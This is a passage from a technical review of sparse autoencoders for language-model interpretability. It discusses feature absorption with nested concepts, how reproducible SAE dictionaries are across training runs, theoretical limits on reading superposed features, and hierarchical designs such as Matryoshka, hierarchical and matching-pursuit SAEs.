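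Even the detection score of 0.917 is less impressive than it looks, because counting words did about as well. The texts apparently contained enough telltale words that detecting a concept didn't require much understanding. The latents that were better at detection were no better at steering. This makes sense if detection and steering use different vectors, since Wu and colleagues detect with the encoder and steer with the decoder.

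Absorption would lower detection scores too, because a general latent would miss texts about its absorbed cases. The benchmark doesn't separate these misses from errors caused by bad labels, so it can't show how much of the shortfall comes from nesting.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

If SAEs recovered the features a model uses, training one twice should give the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with about 33,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others.

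Latents without a counterpart can still be meaningful. One responded to articles and other common words in legal language, and its label predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 96 TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2. They call a latent stable if a similar decoder vector appears in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. They also compared different SAE designs with the same dictionary size.

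| SAE type | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The ReLU design is the most reproducible but the least accurate. In the TopK SAEs, more training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. Removing unstable latents did little harm to the rebuilt vectors or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for their lower activity.

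Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but the subspaces they spanned did reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 features shared a plane. Different SAEs learned the same plane but represented it with different vectors. The same ambiguity exists in the four-word example, because the animal and offset vectors span the same plane as the mammal and bird vectors. But nesting may not explain many of the unstable latents in GPT-2, because their labels mostly describe surface patterns such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

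Agreement between SAEs is also weaker evidence than it seems when concepts are nested. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°, and "animal" and "mammal" are 45° apart in the four-word example. In Shang and colleagues' measurements, parent and child concepts had an average cosine of 0.72. Two SAEs could therefore pass the test when one has a latent for the parent and the other has one for the child. Agreement doesn't rule out absorption either. Absorption follows from the training objective, so SAEs with different starting weights could all develop the same gaps.

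Automatic labels for SAE latents can score highly even when few of the latents are reproducible, as Gerasimov and colleagues found when they trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar problem with a standard benchmark, in which a classifier could use five latents to detect a concept. SAEs with a random encoder or decoder that stayed frozen during training came within 3–8% of fully trained ones. A large enough collection of directions will contain some that happen to be useful, so success on such a test doesn't show that training found the model's own concepts.

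### How many features one can read

An SAE assumes that a model stores far more features than it has coordinates, and that one can read each with a single encoder vector. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng ask how many features this allows. Suppose there are m possible features, at most k are present at once, and the internal vector is the sum of their representation vectors aⱼ, each multiplied by its strength zⱼ. Reading feature i with the probe vector bᵢ then gives

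$$b_i^\top h = z_i\,b_i^\top a_i + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,b_i^\top a_j$$

The last term is interference from the other features. Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are present at once. Garg and colleagues prove that keeping every reading within a fixed error requires at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) coordinates, and that on the order of k² log m are enough. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of coordinates, but doubling the number present at once requires roughly four times as many coordinates. With a non-linear method of reading, the number of coordinates required would grow only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

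To guarantee that 16,384 features can be read to within 0.5 when ten are present, the proof requires random vectors with about 15,500 coordinates, while Gemma-2B has 2,048. That requirement covers the worst possible combination of ten features. But for random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the typical interference from ten features is only about 0.07.

Nesting makes the reading problem harder if each level counts as a separate feature, because a text about a dog then contains "animal", "mammal" and "dog". If every concept came with two ancestors, k would triple and the bound would grow about ninefold. Merging each concept with its ancestors avoids this increase, so absorption might help with interference as well as sparsity. The comparison is only suggestive, because the proof requires every combination of k features to be readable, including impossible ones such as a mammal that isn't an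 animal.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe doesn't substantially change the bound. The result doesn't cover TopK encoders, where each activation depends on all the others.

### What follows from a label, a direction and an activation

Suppose an SAE latent labelled "animal" is inactive on a passage about dogs. The label is a guess based on texts where the latent was active, so at best it supports inferring that a text is about animals when the latent is active. To infer from inactivity that a text isn't about animals, one would also have to test the latent on texts about dogs, eagles and trout, and compare it with a probe trained on labelled texts.

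A latent has an encoder vector, which determines the texts that activate it, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds. In the last layer, one can check the decoder vector against the latent's label by computing its dot product with every word vector. According to the magnitude theorem, the decoder vector of a latent that represents "animal" exactly would have the same dot product with all animal words and a lower one with all others. In the four-word example, the mammal latent's dot product is 2.83 with "dog" and "cat" and 0 with "eagle" and "stone". In earlier layers, one has to change the internal vector and observe the output instead.

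A latent's activation measures how much of its decoder vector the SAE uses to reconstruct a text's vector. Activations of the same latent can be compared between texts, but they aren't probabilities that the concept is present. Even when a latent's activation is zero, another latent may supply its concept's direction. To check this for "animal", one can multiply each active latent's activation by the dot product of its decoder vector with the "animal" direction. For the text at (2, 2, 0), the mammal latent contributes 2.83 · 0.71 = 2, the same amount as the animal latent contributes to a text at (2, 0, 0).

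## Sparse autoencoders designed for nested concepts

A standard SAE can leave gaps in its "animal" latent because training favors using one specific latent over using a general latent plus an offset. Researchers have tried to close these gaps by changing the training objective or the encoder. Tree-shaped dictionaries are older than SAEs. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites work by Jenatton and others on sparse coding, in which a tree restricts which dictionary entries can be active together.

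### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries nested inside one another, like Russian dolls. The smallest dictionary consists of the first m₁ latents, the next of the first m₂, and so on. Each has to rebuild the internal vector h without the later latents, and training minimises the sum of the errors:

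$$\sum_{m\in\{m_1,\dots,m_n\}} \lVert h-\hat h_m\rVert^2$$

where ĥ_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

In the four-word example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only an "animal" latent with the decoder vector (1, 0, 0), and the text vector is (2, 2, 0). If the animal latent is inactive and a later "mammal" latent supplies the whole vector, the full dictionary has no error, but the smallest one has a squared error of 8. If the animal latent has an activation of 2, this error falls to 4, and the later latent only has to add (0, 2, 0). The loss is therefore lower when the parent is active and the child stores an offset. The encoder doesn't enforce this, so a child latent can be active without its parent.

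How well this works depends on the sizes of the dictionaries. If the smallest dictionary had room for separate mammal and bird latents, it could rebuild both kinds of text exactly without an animal latent. Researchers choose the sizes, so they partly decide which concepts count as general.

Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 2,048 latents in the smallest dictionary. They compared it with a BatchTopK SAE, a version of TopK that fixes only the average number of active latents per token. With an average of 40, the results were:

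| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

The last two rows use the first-letter task of Chanin and colleagues, so they show fewer gaps in latents for spelling, and the same may not be true of latents for animals. The small loss in reconstruction is expected because an active parent takes up one of the limited places for active latents. The two designs scored about the same when GPT-4o mini labelled 1,000 latents and predicted where they would be active. The nested design took about 50% longer to train.

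Giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss improved Gemma's predictions from the rebuilt vectors to about the level of the standard SAE, but it made absorption worse. The choice of weights therefore trades accuracy against general latents. In a small model trained on chess, where researchers know the relevant features in advance, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other designs.

The method has nevertheless spread. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 collection uses a Matryoshka loss and covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

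### Children that run only with their parent

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the hierarchy into the network itself. Two of the four authors, Park and Veitch, also worked on the 2025 paper about hierarchical concepts. Their hierarchical SAE processes an internal vector in four steps:

1. A top-level encoder keeps the 32 parent latents with the largest activations. Each contributes its activation times its decoder vector.
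2. For each active parent, a matrix maps the internal vector to a subspace with 4 or 8 dimensions that belongs to that parent.
3. A small SAE in the subspace selects one of the parent's 16 or 64 children.
4. A second matrix maps the child's contribution back to the full space, where it is added to the parent's contribution.

The small SAE runs only if its parent is active, so a child can't be active without its parent. The child stores an offset from the parent's vector. For example, a text about a corgi gets the vector for "dog" plus a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs.

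This rule doesn't prevent every kind of absorption. If "animal" and "dog" are both top-level latents, "dog" can still absorb "animal". A parent's own vector could also be meaningless if its children's vectors compensate. To discourage this, Muchane and colleagues add to the loss 0.1 times the error from using the parents without their children. This is in effect a Matryoshka loss with two nested dictionaries.

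They trained the hierarchical SAE on a billion internal vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, collected from Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the vectors better than a standard TopK SAE across a range of dictionary sizes, and its absorption rate was lower and rose more slowly as the dictionary grew. They present these results only as plots. The reconstruction comparison favours the hierarchical design, which can have up to 64 active latents (32 parents, each with one child), while a standard SAE with k = 32 has only 32. Some of the improvement in reconstruction probably comes from the extra latents rather than the hierarchy.

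Muchane and colleagues also translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight most active latents on the last token in each language. English and French shared about 3.8 of the eight on average in the hierarchical SAE, and about 3.1 in the standard SAE. All six language pairs shared more latents in the hierarchical SAE.

The design departs from the last-layer theory in two ways. In the exact theory, 16 mutually exclusive children form a simplex, which needs 15 dimensions, but the SAE with 16 children per parent gives them only 4. The design also has only two levels, so if "animal" is a parent, its "dog" child has to store everything that distinguishes dogs from animals in general, with no "mammal" level in between.

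The later HiSAE in *Digging Deeper* (2026) relaxes some of these limits by allowing several active children per parent and giving each parent's encoder the full vector. *Tree SAE* (2026), which also learns an explicit tree, reports that its method scales better than Matryoshka SAEs on splitting, absorption and automatic interpretability, especially with smaller dictionaries.

### Matching pursuit

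Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, keep a single dictionary but select the latents one after another. Their encoder uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. It starts with the whole internal vector as the remainder, finds the latent whose decoder vector has the largest dot product with the remainder, and uses this dot product as that latent's activation. It then subtracts the latent's contribution and repeats the search with the new remainder.

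Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0, 0) for animal and (0, 1, 0) for the mammal offset, and the text vector is (3, 2, 0). The first step selects "animal" with an activation of 3, which leaves (0, 2, 0). The second step selects the mammal offset with an activation of 2, which leaves (0, 0, 0). After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the latent just selected, so the next latent tends to store an offset.

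However, this procedure doesn't force the parent to be active. If the dictionary also contains a full mammal latent, (0.71, 0.71, 0), its dot product with the text vector is 3.54, so the procedure selects it first, leaving at most 0.5 for "animal". *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) similarly points out that if an image dictionary contains full concepts, the sparsest explanation of a cat picture is just "cat". The paper's dictionary therefore stores differences, such as mammal minus animal, which requires knowing the hierarchy beforehand.

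Costa and colleagues tested several designs on artificial data with 20 features in a known hierarchy. Eleven were parents, and three of those had three children each. Standard SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided it, but made sibling latents point partly away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered the features exactly when siblings were perpendicular or had a cosine of 0.3. At a cosine of 0.9, it kept the parent and child levels separate but no longer reproduced the similarity between siblings.

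A plausible explanation for the Matryoshka result is that when the parent latent has to reconstruct the data without its children, its best vector shifts towards their average, and each child's vector then has to subtract part of its siblings' vectors. In this hierarchy, siblings would have a cosine of about −0.39 instead of 0 if the parent vector moved all the way to the average.

The comparison somewhat favored matching pursuit. Costa and colleagues tuned the other SAEs to use 1.36 active latents on average, the true number in the data, but let matching pursuit continue until it had reconstructed almost all of the input. Pressure to use few latents causes absorption, so matching pursuit was under less pressure to merge features. Costa and colleagues also trained for 15,000 steps, while Bussmann and colleagues had used 40,000 for their own artificial hierarchy. Longer training might have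 made some of the failed Matryoshka runs succeed.

On the final layers of four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, matching pursuit explained more variance than the other designs with the same number of active latents. This shows that it reconstructs vectors efficiently, but not that it finds hierarchies. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a companion paper, reports that latents with higher average activations tend to be selected first, and interprets this as a progression from coarse to fine. But one would expect this order in almost any data, because the algorithm always selects the latent with the largest dot product and uses that dot product as the activation.

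### How the designs relate to the last-layer theory

| Design | Origin of the idea | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAE | Absorption in standard SAEs | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 |
| Hierarchical SAE | Park and colleagues' concept hierarchies | Gemma 2-2B, layer 20, and word vectors |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | Matching pursuit, and Park and colleagues' right angles | Artificial data and final layers of vision models |

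Costa and colleagues take from the 2025 theory the idea that vectors are perpendicular across levels of a hierarchy but may overlap within a level. This idea matches the theory only if the dictionary stores offsets, because full parent and child vectors have a large cosine.

Of these three designs, only the hierarchical SAE has been applied to a language model's stored word vectors. Muchane and colleagues removed rare tokens from Gemma 2-2B's vocabulary, whitened the remaining 186,032 word vectors, and trained an SAE with 2,048 parent latents, each with 32 children. For "Chicago", the active parents included one for large cities and one for US states. The active child of the US states parent responded to Midwestern states. Without whitening, the latents had no coherent meaning. This supports whitening, but the evidence consists of selected examples. For most words, the child latents were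 hardly active.

The experiment also used word vectors, not text vectors, so it doesn't show what an SAE would find in the last layer while the model processes text. At layer 20, Muchane and colleagues measured error by ordinary Euclidean distance and scaled every internal vector to length one, so vectors from different texts no longer differed in length.

### What each encoder can find

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that an SAE's encoder limits which concepts the SAE can discover. A latent can represent one concept only if the region of the space where the latent is active matches the region the concept occupies, and the encoder determines what shapes the latent's region can have.

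| Encoder | Where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU or JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary can separate |
| TopK | In a range of directions where it beats most other latents | Those separated by angle, with equal numbers of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a stored point | Those separated by distance |

Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, an SAE whose activations depend on the distances between the internal vector and a set of stored points. In one test, they placed clusters of points at different distances from the origin of a plane. ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified an outer cluster perfectly, but for an inner one their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, never exceeded 0.5. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters. In another test, the clusters varied in 6 to 126 dimensions, and a TopK SAE could explain 80% of a cluster's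 variance only if k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster varied in.

Nested concepts can cause the same problem. In the four-word example, a TopK SAE can have a latent for "animal of unspecified kind", but a ReLU SAE can't. This extends the argument of Hindupur and colleagues, who studied only concepts that exclude one another.

Their argument is convincing for single latents, but a group of latents can still cover a concept that no single latent matches. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes this distinction for curved shapes. An SAE that treats concepts as directions can capture a shape with a group of latents whose span contains it, while an SAE that treats concepts as points can place landmarks along the shape. Whether an SAE has found a concept therefore depends partly on whether groups of latents count.

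### Whether a learned hierarchy describes the model

A hierarchical SAE built with 16 children per parent has parents and children in its dictionary whatever data it is trained on, so their presence is not evidence that the language model organises concepts hierarchically. Matryoshka SAEs also put broadly useful latents first whatever the data, because the early latents have to reconstruct the input without the later ones.

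The families only partly resemble the hierarchies in WordNet. Muchane and colleagues show a "marriage" parent with children for engagement and divorce, and a "Bay Area" parent with a child for Stanford. These families group related topics, and a child need not be a kind of its parent. Divorce, for example, isn't a kind of marriage. The hierarchy theorem, however, concerns concepts like "mammal", whose members all belong to the parent category.

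Right angles between parents and offsets would also be weak evidence. If a parent's activation minimises the error left after subtracting the parent's contribution, that error is perpendicular to the parent's vector whatever the data. Matching pursuit guarantees this at every step, and the losses of the other two designs encourage it. The same caution applies to *Tree SAE*, which uses its learned tree to study the geometry of hierarchical concepts.

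A hierarchical SAE should also find the same hierarchy each time it is trained. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a Matryoshka loss doesn't guarantee the same latents across training runs. One could train the SAE several times and check whether the same child latents join the same parents. Training it on artificial data without a hierarchy would show how often it produces convincing families of latents that don't reflect any structure in the data.

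In the last layer, one could test this more directly by training each design on text vectors and using the magnitude theorem to check its "animal" decoder vector against the word vectors. None of the designs uses the word vectors in its loss when trained on text vectors, so training would not force agreement with the theorem.
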